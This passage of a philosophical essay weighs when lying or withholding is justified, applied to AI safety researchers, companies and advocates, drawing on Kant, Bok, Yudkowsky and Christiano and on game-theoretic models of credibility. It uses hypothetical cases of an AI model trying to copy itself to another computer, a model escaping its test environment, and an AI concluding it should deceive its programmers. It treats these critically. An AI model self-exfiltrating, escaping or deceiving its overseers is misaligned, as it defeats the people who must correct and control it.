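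This exception permits lying to someone who is using deceit or force, but not to someone who merely has bad aims. An engineer could lie to a thief who was trying to trick her into handing over a dangerous AI model. She could not lie to voters, even if she expected them to panic or to ignore a risk she thought serious, because they are neither deceiving nor coercing her.

### Bok's publicity test

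Kant and Korsgaard give the would-be liar principles to apply, but Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), was more worried about how he would apply them. According to Robert Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* (2007), Bok starts with a strong presumption against lying. Everyone benefits from living among people who mostly tell the truth, and a liar takes that benefit without doing his share to maintain it. Liars also easily convince themselves that they are lying in a good cause, while their victims rarely agree. Bok's publicity test is meant to correct for this bias.

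Someone considering a lie first looks for an honest way to get the same result. If he can't find one, he weighs the reasons for and against the lie, including his relationship to the people he would deceive and the effect on truthfulness in general. He then asks how reasonable people would respond to his justification. Because he may imagine them as more sympathetic than they are, he should consult friends and colleagues, and then people whose outlook and loyalties differ from his. If he can't consult anyone, he has to imagine what these people would say. The lie is justified only if a reasonable public, including people in the position of those he deceives, could accept it.

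A person doesn't have to warn someone he is about to deceive, but he must be able to defend the general practice openly. People can agree in public that householders may lie to murderers, just as they can agree that police may use unmarked cars. Esoteric morality fails this test because it depends on secrecy.

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI model tried to copy itself to another computer in 3 of 100 trials, and only after she had told it to pursue its goal no matter what. She wants a law requiring safety tests, so she reports 30 attempts and leaves out the instruction. She could have honestly reported the 3 attempts and the conditions, argued that 3 per cent is too many for a system that millions of people use, and run more trials. The law's benefits have to be weighed against the chance that lawmakers will write it around a problem that barely exists, and against the harm of making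 people less likely to believe the next warning. Bok gives the example of a warning about a poisoned well, which people would ignore if they could not tell true statements from false ones.

The researcher would also have to defend the practice to the legislators who relied on her figure, to the engineers the law would bind, and to other safety researchers. Even legislators who favoured the law would want the real number, since they have to decide how strict to make it. If everyone agreed that researchers may inflate frightening results for a good cause, readers would discount those results, and inflating them would no longer work.

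Suppose a company's model escapes its test environment and runs on a stranger's server for two days. The company shuts it down and, fearing a panic, tells reporters there was a routine outage. It could instead have said that the model got out, that engineers had stopped it, and that the company would withhold the technical details until it had fixed the flaw. The company is the one predicting a panic, and it also gains the most from silence. The server's owner, who might want to check for damage, would hardly accept that prediction as a reason to keep him ignorant.

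Fear of panic sometimes justifies concealing something. British railway stations have used a loudspeaker call for "Inspector Sands" to alert staff to a possible fire without frightening passengers. The practice is well known, and most people seem content with it. The concealment lasts a few minutes, and if there is a fire, staff tell everyone to leave. The company's story has no such end point, and it keeps people from protecting themselves.

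### Whose decision it is

The researcher who exaggerates a danger and the company that hides one both take a decision away from the public. The people who would bear the risk from AI should decide how much of it to accept and what to give up to reduce it. If they vote on a false account of the danger, the deceiver has partly chosen the result.

The political scientist Joseph Nye (2016) writes in Project Syndicate that President Lyndon Johnson gave a highly embellished description of a North Vietnamese attack on American ships in 1964, during the Vietnam War. This led Congress to pass the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorised him to use force. Congress still made the decision, but it relied on an inaccurate account of the attack. Nye thinks Franklin Roosevelt had set a bad precedent in 1941 by lying about a German attack on the destroyer *Greer*. Later presidents with worse reasons could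 follow that precedent, even though many people would excuse Roosevelt because of the war he was preparing for.

One objection is that the public may decide badly. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, people keep the right to decide even when their judgement is poor. Others may try to convince them that they are making a mistake, but may not deceive them to prevent it. A harder objection is that a bad decision about AI could also harm children, foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. This limits what one country's voters may fairly decide. But the deceiver hasn't consulted those people either, so their exclusion doesn't give him the authority to decide for everyone.

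A would-be censor may ask people to trust him because he has been right and honest before. LessWrong users argued over this kind of trust in 2010, after Yudkowsky deleted a post about an idea he thought could harm people who read about it, and banned discussion of it. His defenders said they could not explain the danger without spreading the idea, and that his record on other subjects had earned him some trust. Critics answered that good conduct in public is weak evidence of a person's real aims, and that writing well about rationality does not make someone a good judge of such risks.

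The critics were right that reputation alone is not enough. A censor with something to hide would build a good reputation and say they couldn't give their reasons, just as an honest one would. Even an honest censor may have misjudged the danger, and the ban keeps most people from finding the mistake. One defender suggested watching whether Yudkowsky also banned other topics, and pointed out that plenty of criticism of him stayed up. That is some evidence about his motives but little evidence about whether the idea was dangerous. To test that, someone who doubted the danger would have had to examine the idea and report back.

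### When honesty would be catastrophic

Suppose officials can stop a nuclear bomb from killing a million people only by lying to the public for a day. An absolutist says they must not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish." Many people would take this as proof that something is wrong with the theory.

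Threshold deontology holds that a duty gives way when enough is at stake. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) describes the version that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. In Moore's version, one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if the total result would be better, but at some larger number torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. In other versions, a lesser wrong requires a smaller emergency, so a lie would be easier to justify than torture.

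Critics ask why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 900. Alexander also points out the odd consequence that if 999 people are in danger, it may become permissible to pull in one more, because one may then kill an innocent person to save all 1,000. Hurd (2018) describes Alexander's complaint in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* as being that thresholds are an alien element, added to deontology in desperation to avoid counterexamples.

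A more practical difficulty, as with the *Hydro*, is that a large enough feared harm outweighs almost any doubt about its probability. If the threshold is 1,000 expected deaths, a risk that AI will kill all eight billion people passes it at any probability above 1 in 8 million. Almost everyone who worries about AI puts the risk higher than that, so for them the emergency would never end and the duty not to deceive would never apply to their work. The exception may also spread to smaller emergencies. Korsgaard asks why, if very bad consequences excuse breaking a rule, slightly bad ones do not. A review of Bok's book in The New York Review of Books describes her example from medicine, where deceiving patients with placebos can spread from treatment and diagnosis to experiments.

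Defenders of thresholds can accept some vagueness about the exact number. Nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, but midnight is clearly night. They cannot rely on the size of the harm alone, though, or every claimed emergency could become an exception. Cook, who defends thresholds in a thesis, describes the cases that are hard for absolutists as catastrophes that people could prevent only by violating a duty, and would certainly prevent by doing so. An exception designed for those cases need not cover a lie that might slightly reduce a risk.

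Korsgaard suggests a further limit, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. In his theory, inefficiency justifies restricting people's liberty only when it is so bad that their liberty is no longer real. Applied to deception, this would mean that one may lie to the public only when the truth would destroy its ability to decide anything, as when hearing the word "fire" in a burning building would cause a deadly crush. Under Bok's test, the liar also cannot be the only judge of whether the conditions hold, and must be ready to defend himself openly once the emergency is over.

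This is the best reply, and it rules out most of the lies that people in AI safety might be tempted to tell. A researcher who spends months campaigning for a law has time to make an honest case, can't be certain a lie would prevent a disaster, and is addressing people who are able to decide for themselves. She may still wrongly believe she is in an emergency, but others can check afterwards whether she had time and honest alternatives. This is much easier than checking her estimate of the chance of human extinction.

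The narrower exception makes the sinking of the *Hydro* harder to defend than a simple count of lives does, because nobody could be certain that the cargo mattered. Someone who thinks the saboteurs acted rightly would have to argue that Norwegians under occupation could have accepted a policy of sabotage without warning, knowing that they might be on the ferry themselves.

### Why declared withholding can pass

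Christian writers looked for ways to avoid both lying and betrayal long before Kant. In the *Introduction* to his 2025 book on Kant's essay, Timmermann retells Augustine's story of Firmus, a North African bishop who was hiding a fugitive from the emperor. Firmus told the emperor's messengers that he could neither lie nor betray the man, and he held to this under torture. Augustine saw that the case is harder if the messengers ask whether the man is in a particular place, because refusing to answer then gives him away. He recommended answering, "I know where he is but I will never point it out."

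The murderer in Kant's example demands a yes or no, but a company or researcher can nearly always say that they are withholding something. Korsgaard explains why this is different from lying. A patient who tells her doctor not to inform her if she is fatally ill agrees to remain uninformed, not to be deceived. The public could likewise agree that a company should not publish the questions that got its model to help design a dangerous virus.

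A company can announce a policy of withholding some material from its safety reports without defeating the policy's purpose. People who dislike the policy then know about it, and can demand that inspectors see the withheld material or trust the company less until someone does. Announcing a policy of false reassurance would defeat its purpose, because people would no longer believe the company's reassurances.

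Even if a company openly declared that it would never discuss its models' failures, a reasonable public would object, because it needs to know about failures to decide how much risk to accept. A refusal can also give away the secret, as Augustine saw. If a company describes every harmless incident and then declines to comment on one, people will guess that something serious has happened. Korsgaard observes that silence arouses suspicion because people normally answer questions, and that it would not do so where refusing was common. A company that wants to keep a certain kind of information secret should therefore refuse to discuss it whether the news is good or bad. For example, it could decline to say which attacks had got past its safeguards even in months when none had.

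## The case that those who count consequences should still not lie

A consequentialist can reject everything Kant and Korsgaard wrote about the right not to be deceived and still have good reasons not to lie. Yudkowsky, whose honesty some AI-box sceptics doubted, gave three in essays published in October 2008, all concerning human fallibility. People are bad at judging when a lie would do more good than harm, and they tend to err on the side of lying.

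He concluded that people need ethical injunctions, which are rules not to do something even when you think doing it would be best. One example in *Ethical Injunctions* is a rule never to murder an innocent person who has helped you. If you conclude that you should commit such a murder, you are much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception.

Yudkowsky compares this to programmers who are still adjusting an AI's goals. If the AI concludes that it ought to deceive them, they have probably given it the wrong goals. They would want it to shut down as soon as it reached that conclusion rather than reconsider, because it would be reconsidering with the same faulty goals.

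### Three reasons to distrust an argument for lying

The first reason is that human judgement favours the person judging. *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* calls this running on "corrupted hardware". Yudkowsky's example is the revolutionary who sincerely thinks he is better than the corrupt rulers, takes power, and becomes corrupt himself. In Yudkowsky's account, people evolved to feel altruistic while seizing power because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Your feeling that breaking the rules would benefit everyone is therefore weak evidence that it would.

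This argument applies best to lies that benefit the liar. A researcher who inflates a frightening result to get a law passed may also get funding and attention, and a company that hides an accident keeps its customers. Kant's householder gains nothing by lying to the murderer, so the argument gives him little reason to doubt himself. Yudkowsky accepts that the rule depends on the direction of the bias. Creatures that overestimated how much their own gains hurt others would need the opposite rule to keep them from refusing to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

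One commenter asked Yudkowsky to define "corrupt" and to check whether powerful people are more corrupt than others. The essay offers an evolutionary story and an appeal to history, but no measurements, so it doesn't show how large the bias is.

The second reason is that a lie can go disastrously wrong in a way the liar never considered. Yudkowsky calls such lies black-swan bets because they may succeed several times before one failure wipes out all the gains. Suppose a safety team tells colleagues that its monitoring tool catches every attempt by a model to cheat, because admitting the gaps would delay a project. The lie avoids some arguments for a year. Then a team the liars have never met, unaware of the gaps, relies on the tool to guard a much more dangerous model.

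Yudkowsky thinks deceiving oneself is even worse, because a person who doesn't know the truth cannot estimate the harm of not knowing it. Someone may get years of comfort from prayer, then find a lump and pray instead of seeing a doctor. Yudkowsky grants that false beliefs have often helped people, just as some lottery tickets win, but it is hard to know in advance which beliefs will help.

The third reason is that facts are connected, so other facts can expose a lie and the liar has to tell more lies to cover it. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, a man falsely says he was on a business trip. When asked what it was about, he says a confidential negotiation with a major client. The other person is delighted to be trusted with this and wants to phone the man's boss to say thank you, so the man has to say that the boss is out of the office. A liar may also not know which facts could expose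 him. If he lies about which beach a pebble came from, a geologist might see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock.

The researcher in the earlier example reports that a model tried to copy itself 30 times in 100 trials, when it did so only 3 times. Her co-author may ask for the logs. Another laboratory may repeat the experiment and get 3. If she explains the difference by saying that she used an earlier version of the model, the company that made it can check. If there are 20 such connected facts, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing her, her total risk is about 33 per cent. If she thinks of only five of them, she will estimate her risk at just under 10 per cent, the break-even point calculated earlier for a lie that does ten times as much harm when exposed as it does good.

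Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating. They said many lies go undetected because nobody cares enough to check, and he had conceded in the essay that not all lies come out. Some lies are also connected to few other facts. Faking a result in the AI-box experiment would take only two people and one private conversation, while a published experiment leaves data and code, and colleagues remember what happened. The argument is therefore stronger against misreporting research than against lying about a private game. It also favours silence over lying, because someone who says nothing has no false story to maintain.

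### How often an argument for lying is a false alarm

If lying is seldom the best choice, a small bias towards it can make most arguments for lying wrong. Suppose lying is best in 1 case in 1,000, and a person always recognises that case. Suppose lying also wrongly seems best to him in 2 per cent of the other 999 cases, or about 20. Lying then seems best to him in about 21 cases but is best in only one of them. When he concludes that he should lie, he is therefore wrong about 95 per cent of the time, even though he correctly judges 98 per cent of the cases where lying is not best.

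The result depends heavily on how rare justified lies are. If lying were best in 1 case in 20, the same person would be right about 72 per cent of the time when he thought he should lie. This is a reason to treat a murderer at the door differently from a press release, since most people hiding a friend from a killer should lie and very few people writing a press release should.

Being right 5 per cent of the time could also be enough if the benefit were enormous. Suppose the one justified lie does 10,000 units of good and each of the 20 mistaken ones does 100 units of harm. Someone who lies in all 21 cases does 8,000 units of net good. But if each mistaken lie does 1,000 units of harm, he does 10,000 units of net harm. So when the stakes are high, the false-alarm argument works only together with the argument about disastrous failures. In AI safety both arguments often apply, because a false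 report about a dangerous system can lead people to make catastrophic decisions about it.

### Can one allow for the bias and then lie?

The main objection is that a consequentialist can account for bias, unforeseen disasters and the risk of exposure, and should lie if lying would still have better consequences than not lying.

Checking again can work in principle. Suppose the person in the example rechecks each of his 21 cases, and the second check also passes 2 per cent of the mistaken ones. On average, fewer than one of the 20 mistaken cases will survive, and he will be right about 71 per cent of the time when lying still seems best. But this assumes that mistakes in the two checks are unrelated. If the same bias affects both, the second check may pass all 20 mistaken cases again, and he will still be right only 5 per cent of the time.

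Yudkowsky raised the objection himself in *Ethical Injunctions* and replied, in part, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" A person who wants to lie will also want to conclude that he has corrected enough for his bias. A more independent check would have to come from someone with different interests, as in Bok's publicity test, but a liar who needs secrecy can't easily ask for one.

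He also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always argued for looser rules, though unbiased recalculation should sometimes make the rules stricter, as he said it had made his own. Some of these people urged him to lie about the Singularity, the expected arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, to win more supporters. None of them mentioned bias, unforeseen disasters or the need to protect one lie with others. This is good evidence about the people who came to him with such advice, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because someone who quietly adopts a stricter rule has no reason to argue with him about it.

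Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether he could endorse injunctions that bind in every possible situation, because the universe is not kind enough for him to trust that. He also wrote that he could not say a word against the sinking of the *Hydro*. Yet the sinking comes close to breaking his own rule about murder, since the saboteurs did not warn the watchman who had helped them.

This is a reasonable concession, but it weakens the reassurance that the injunctions give to other people. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone could decide that he has reached one of the exceptions. (*Prices or Bindings?*, which Yudkowsky published the next day, takes up the problem of trusting such a person.)

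### What FTX can show

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 gave these essays new readers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A jury later convicted him of fraud. On 10 November, as the exchange was failing, the title of a post on the movement's forum called fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable. The post linked to *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, as did several others that month.

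Those posts show what people in the movement feared, but they are not evidence of Bankman-Fried's motives. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, gave more direct evidence at his trial. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing did not work.

Even if he said this, it doesn't prove that the belief caused the fraud. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, and Bankman-Fried denied that he meant to defraud anyone. In messages to a Vox reporter after the collapse, he had largely agreed that his talk of ethics was a front. A sincere altruist with biased judgement and a cynic who used altruism as cover might have behaved the same way. We also can't infer from FTX how often consequentialists commit fraud, because those who stay honest don't make the news.

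### Christiano's rule and Yudkowsky's

Injunctions require people to stop calculating consequences in certain cases. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed changing the calculation instead. He picks the action whose consequences he likes best, but he evaluates each action as if picking it caused everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would pick it.

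When he considers breaking a promise to you, he counts the harm that would have followed if you had known from the start that he would break it in these circumstances. This harm is usually large, because he made the promise so that you would rely on it. He must count it even if he can break the promise secretly, so the rule excludes the acts that Sidgwick thought were right only in secret. The researcher with the inflated result fails the rule for the same reason she fails Bok's test.

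Christiano argues on practical grounds that a person's willingness to cheat can make others trust him less even if nobody catches him, because they judge him by his reputation, by how similar people have behaved and by their impression of his character. He also argues that a low chance of getting caught helps less than it seems to. Suppose one betrayal has a 50 per cent chance of discovery and another has a 5 per cent chance. If people react ten times as strongly when they discover the second, the expected harm to the cheat is the same. Christiano gives reasons to expect roughly this, such as people's suspicion of anyone who cheats when he probably won't get caught, but the tenfold figure is an estimate.

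One critic replied that people trust those who meet society's ordinary standards of honesty, so a private definition of integrity might not earn their trust. Six years later Christiano still broadly endorsed the rule, but he had come to think that his earlier attempts to justify such norms purely by their consequences involved some motivated reasoning.

Yudkowsky proposed his own rule in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). A person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should also be truthful about the kinds of situations in which they would lie. He stressed that the second part does not excuse lies that break the first. Anyone who lies should be willing to defend the lie publicly, including to people who have never heard of the rule, as one that even an unusually honest person ought to tell.

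The two rules differ when refusing to answer would give something away. Suppose a friend asks where you were last night, and you were on a date with someone who wants it kept secret. If you say "I can't tell you", your friend may guess. Christiano says he will probably lie if a refusal would reveal what he wants to hide. Yudkowsky uses almost this example and says he would decline to answer, because keeping a date secret is not important enough to justify a lie. He would lie, even to a friend, to protect a fugitive whose life or freedom was at stake.

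The difference would matter if a reporter asked an engineer whether a model had escaped its test environment. Christiano's full rule is stricter than his remark about refusals, which seems to permit a denial. Under the full rule, the engineer has to imagine that the reporter already knows she would deny an escape, so even her true denials would be worthless. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she would have to consider whether she could defend the lie in public, and for the reasons Bok gives, she probably couldn't. Both rules therefore count against lying about AI accidents, although they differ about dates.

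Avoiding false statements may also matter less to listeners than to speakers. Yudkowsky cites *The surprising costs of silence*. In its seven experiments with 3,883 people, speakers often thought leaving something out was more ethical than telling a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, adds that words are ambiguous, so someone can avoid literal falsehoods without being very informative.

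### Should AI safety advocates say everything they believe?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023), two founders of the AI company Conjecture, accused many people in AI safety of hiding their beliefs to keep their influence. They claimed that these people privately thought a saner world would already have stopped work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. These people also thought, they claimed, that continuing carried more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but in public they promoted safety frameworks that let companies go on building more capable models.

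Leahy and Alfour said that this made their own work harder. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt, and opponents used the frameworks to make a halt look extreme. Leahy and Alfour counted it as lying when people hide their beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe something false. Under the usual, narrower definition, most of what they describe is misleading people or concealed withholding. It can still do the harm they complain of, because officials who don't know that experts are holding something back will misjudge what the experts think.

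Christiano, whom they had singled out, replied that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought the post misrepresented what people believed. He roughly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 35 per cent, falling to 25 per cent if an executive order paused the scaling up of AI in 2024, 5 per cent with a good regulator enforcing something like the frameworks, and 3 per cent with a decade-long international halt that included computer hardware. Someone with these estimates could honestly prefer a regulator to a simple pause, so support for the frameworks is not in itself evidence of concealment.

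Eli Tyre had better evidence that some advocates were holding back, because he had talked with people in AI policy while evaluating grants. Many of them argued for regulation by pointing to biological weapons designed with AI. He thought they sincerely feared such weapons but worried more about AI taking control, and left that out because it would hurt their credibility. Tyre did not count this as lying, though he would if someone answered a direct question with a falsely low estimate. He also admitted that they knew much more than he did about how officials would react.

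The commenters then discussed a Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said that he didn't know and recommended tests and audits. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed. Arthur Conmy replied that the question was about timing. Ben Pace pointed out that Peters had asked specifically about apocalyptic risks, and concluded that Matheny had avoided the question. Pace called this hiding rather than lying. They were all partly guessing at Matheny's beliefs, so the example doesn't show whether he concealed anything.

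An honest alternative was available and took only a few sentences. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in the same discussion that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, but that he did not think a generic government pause would be good policy. He could state his belief without committing himself to the campaign for a pause. He compared the issue to climate change, where he thought scientists' warnings of the danger had helped but pressing scientists to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm.

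In *On lies and liars*, Alfour answered some of the criticism. He accepted lying to a murderer, or to people prying into one's private life, but held that the standard should be extremely high when the subject is human extinction. He also widened his definition of lying to cover any communication that predictably makes people more wrong, even by accident. This definition is useful for deciding whom to rely on, but it is a poor basis for accusing people of cowardice, because it also counts an honest person who repeats his group's mistakes as a liar.

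Later contributions gave more reasons to be frank. *Deep honesty* argues that capable listeners are especially likely to notice a slanted pitch and have no reason to tell the speaker, who never learns what the slant lost him. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people react to how a speaker presents the danger, and take it less seriously if he seems ashamed of his concern.

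*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) turned the dispute to company employees, asking them to say that a saner world would coordinate not to build existentially dangerous AI. Some did so in the comments. An Anthropic researcher who worked on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. The researcher regularly said such things inside the company, with few social consequences. Others opposed a ban on its merits, so an employee's silence about one may reflect real disagreement.

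In the discussion of the post, a Google DeepMind researcher defended holding back, arguing that a ban was politically unrealistic and that blunt public statements could reduce one's influence inside a company. The researcher said that large companies let employees speak to the media only if they trust them to be careful, so audiences should assume that someone who represents a company is not fully speaking their mind. The researcher conceded that some listeners might draw false conclusions from a recent podcast interview, but thought holding back was worth that risk.

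The researcher's main opponent replied that officials look to the laboratories for signs of danger, and that several elected officials had remarked that the laboratories had given no such warning. He thought employees who would prefer a halt should at least say so in interviews. If a company would bar them from interviews for saying so, he thought they would probably do more good elsewhere.

The DeepMind researcher did much of what the second half of Yudkowsky's rule requires by explaining when they would hold back. But the explanation was in a forum thread that most of the podcast's listeners would never read. An employee who withholds opinions could be open about it by saying in the interview itself that they have opinions about AI policy they will not discuss.

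## Why promises may lose credibility as the stakes rise

A rule against lying reassures other people only if they expect the speaker to follow it even when he has a lot to lose by telling the truth. But people are more likely to break a promise when they gain more by breaking it. A company that has promised to hold back a dangerous AI model may keep its word if the delay loses it only a few customers, but break it if the delay would let a rival take over the market. And if people know that someone would lie for a great enough end, they have reason to disbelieve him whenever such an end is at stake.

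How tempted someone is to break a promise doesn't always match how much other people doubt it. An honest person with a reputation for ruthlessness may convince nobody despite keeping every promise, and everyone may believe a charming stranger who later cheats.

### The seal of the confessional

Yudkowsky argued for the point about disbelief in *Prices or Bindings?*, the essay that FAWS cited in his defence. The title refers to whether people have a price at which they would sell their ethics, or are bound by them whatever the consequences. Many people's price is low. When an economist left baskets of bagels in offices with a cashbox beside them, people paid for only about 89 per cent of the bagels. Knut Haukelid, who led the sinking of the *Hydro*, had a much higher price. Yudkowsky considered just urging people to raise their price, but doubted that this would be enough.

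Yudkowsky gives the example of a priest who hears a serial killer confess to six murders and say he plans more. He thinks the priest should not turn the killer in. The killer came only because he trusted the seal of the confessional, so without it the priest would have had no chance to talk him out of killing again. A psychiatrist might be tempted to break confidentiality "just this once", and a killer who knows that will stay away. A priest who broke the seal would face condemnation from his whole church, even if he did it to stop a murderer. One reader pointed out that the law requires psychiatrists to report a patient whose threat to kill they believe.

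Yudkowsky then imagines a man who tells a secular confessor that tomorrow he will wipe out humanity with something he has made in his laboratory. Yudkowsky compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The man has already cooperated by talking, because he expected the confessor to cooperate by staying silent. Yudkowsky does not find it obvious that the confessor should now betray him. More generally, he argues that if others can guess that you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, your words become "the whistling of the wind" at that moment.

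This depends on how well the man can guess what the confessor will do. Suppose 100 people are planning catastrophes. If they all know that the confessor never talks, they all confess, and he persuades 10 of them to stop. A confessor who would call the police hears nothing from the people who see through him, but he stops everyone he fools, so he prevents more catastrophes than the silent confessor if he fools more than 10 people. One reader complained that Yudkowsky's reasoning lets you break your word to anyone who isn't clever enough to see it coming. Yudkowsky would reply that looking trustworthy is hard to separate from being trustworthy. He hoped that brain scans might one day let a confessor prove that he meant his oath.

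Another reader asked what Haukelid should have done if he could only have boarded the ship by promising not to harm it. The question is awkward because Yudkowsky would not condemn the sinking. Replying that the occupiers expected deception anyway would excuse the broken promise by weighing how much harm it did, which a binding rule is supposed to forbid.

### What a report is worth

A known willingness to lie weakens a report of success as evidence, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose a reader thinks that 5 per cent of new methods for stopping AI models from deceiving their users work, and that researchers report every real success. Out of 1,000 such methods, 50 work and 950 fail. If researchers also report 1 per cent of the failures as successes, there are 9.5 false reports on average, so 50 out of 59.5 reports are true. A report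 of success then raises the reader's confidence that a method works from 5 per cent to 84 per cent. If researchers would report half of the failures as successes, there are 475 false reports, so only 50 out of 525 are true, and a report raises the reader's confidence to just 9.5 per cent.

If f is the share of failures that researchers would report as successes, a report of success changes the reader's belief that the work succeeded from 5 per cent to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95f). The report is uninformative, leaving the belief at 5 per cent, only when f is 1, meaning that everyone reports success whatever happened.

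Readers seldom know which kind of researcher they are dealing with. Suppose that one researcher in ten would always claim success when the fate of the world seemed to depend on it, while the other nine would misreport only 1 per cent of their failures. Then f is 0.109, and a report of success raises the reader's belief to about 33 per cent. If none of the ten had seen a great cause to serve, their reports would have raised it to 84 per cent. The nine honest researchers lose most of their credibility because of what the tenth would do. The same calculation applies to promises if we replace methods that work with companies that mean to keep their word.

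Some statements stay credible even when the speaker might lie. If researchers lie only to make their methods look good, every admission of failure in this example is true, so a reader can still believe it. A campaigner who wants to alarm the public has the opposite bias, so readers should ask for more evidence for his frightening results than for his reassuring ones. Listeners therefore need to consider whether a speaker would lie and which lie he would want to tell.

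### When it pays to keep a promise

Economists study temptation with repeated games, which are models in which the same parties deal with each other again and again. Suppose that breaking a promise brings a one-time gain G, after which nobody ever trusts the promiser again. Being trusted is worth v to him in each period. He gives the next period a weight of d compared with the present one, where d is less than 1 because he is impatient or because the relationship may end. By breaking the promise he loses dv in the next period, d²v in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). A purely self-interested person keeps the promise only if

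G ≤ dv/(1 − d).

If v is 1 and d is 0.9, the limit is 9, so he will resist a gain of 5 but not a gain of 20. To resist 20, he would have to care more about the future, with d at about 0.952 or above. This assumes that cheats always get caught. If the chance of getting caught is only 50 per cent, the limit falls to 4.5, and he will no longer resist a gain of 5.

A record of kept promises is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A company that has turned down a hundred gains of 5 has shown that its limit is at least 5, but it would have the same record whether the limit was 9 or 900. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In these models, a person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that reputation.

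The example so far has raised the gain but not the value of trust. High stakes weaken a promise only when the temptation to break it grows faster than the value of being trusted. As with lies, they make no difference if the two rise in proportion. With a gain of 100 and v at 20, for example, the limit is 180 and the promise still holds. A single large prize could easily make the temptation grow faster. This is less likely if the stakes are high because customers and governments have become more worried about AI, since they will then punish a breach more severely for years.

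The formula also assumes that the promiser has a future in which trust will matter. Someone who thinks keeping his promise will probably lead to a catastrophe can't count on that. If he gives himself only a 1 in 10 chance of being around to benefit from people's trust, the limit shrinks from 9 to 0.9, and a gain of 1 is enough to make him break his word. Breaking the promise may instead make him so powerful that he no longer needs anyone's trust. Thomas Hobbes raised this possibility through a character he called the Fool, who wonders whether injustice might be reasonable when it puts a man beyond the reproaches and power of others. A company that expected to control the first superhuman AI might reason the same way.

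Higher stakes can also make a promise more credible. If someone has promised not to run a dangerous experiment, breaking the promise puts his own future at risk, so self-interest gives him a reason to keep it. The promise's credibility therefore depends largely on whether he thinks breaking it is more dangerous than keeping it. He is not a good judge of that if he already wants to break it.

### Price wars during booms

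Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, applied this reasoning to firms that keep their prices high without an enforceable contract. Each firm could take the whole market by slightly undercutting the others, but it holds back because they would respond by permanently cutting their prices to cost. In the model, demand varies randomly. The firms see current demand before they set their prices, but it doesn't help them predict future demand.

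Suppose five firms each earn 10 in an ordinary period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the 40 they would have earned. In a boom each firm earns 20, so the gain from undercutting is 80. The punishment is the loss of expected future profits, which is the same in both cases because a boom now does not change the odds of a boom later. If that loss is 60, the firms can sustain the full monopoly price in ordinary periods but not in booms.

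The firms foresee the problem and preserve their agreement by lowering the boom price until each earns only 15. Cheating would then gain a firm 60, which is no more than it would lose from the punishment. The "price war" in the paper's title is this agreement on a lower price, which the firms are still willing to keep. If they could choose only between the full monopoly price and all-out competition, they would compete during booms. The results are weaker when firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and in some of those cases higher demand makes cheating less attractive.

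Rotemberg and Saloner found some historical evidence that collusion breaks down when demand is high. One case was a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. An earlier study had estimated how badly its members broke their agreement each year. They shipped between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels in the three worst years, 1881, 1884 and 1885, and between 2.2 and 4.1 million in the other four years from 1880 to 1886. The cheating may partly explain the heavier shipments, since price cuts could have attracted traffic. Closures of the lake route, which sent more grain to the railways, are better evidence because the cartel had no control over them. Between April and December, the route was closed for 58 to 69 days in the bad years and 35 to 58 days in the others. American carmakers also seem to have competed in 1955, when production rose 45 per cent, and colluded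 in the slower years just before and after.

The result depends on booms being temporary. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991), John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington assume that firms expect demand to rise and fall in a cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions because they have less future profit to lose. *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, by Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger, similarly finds that firms' best collusive prices may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* finds little evidence in American manufacturing of outright price wars in either booms or recessions. Its evidence does fit the milder prediction that prices in the most profitable industries move against the business cycle.

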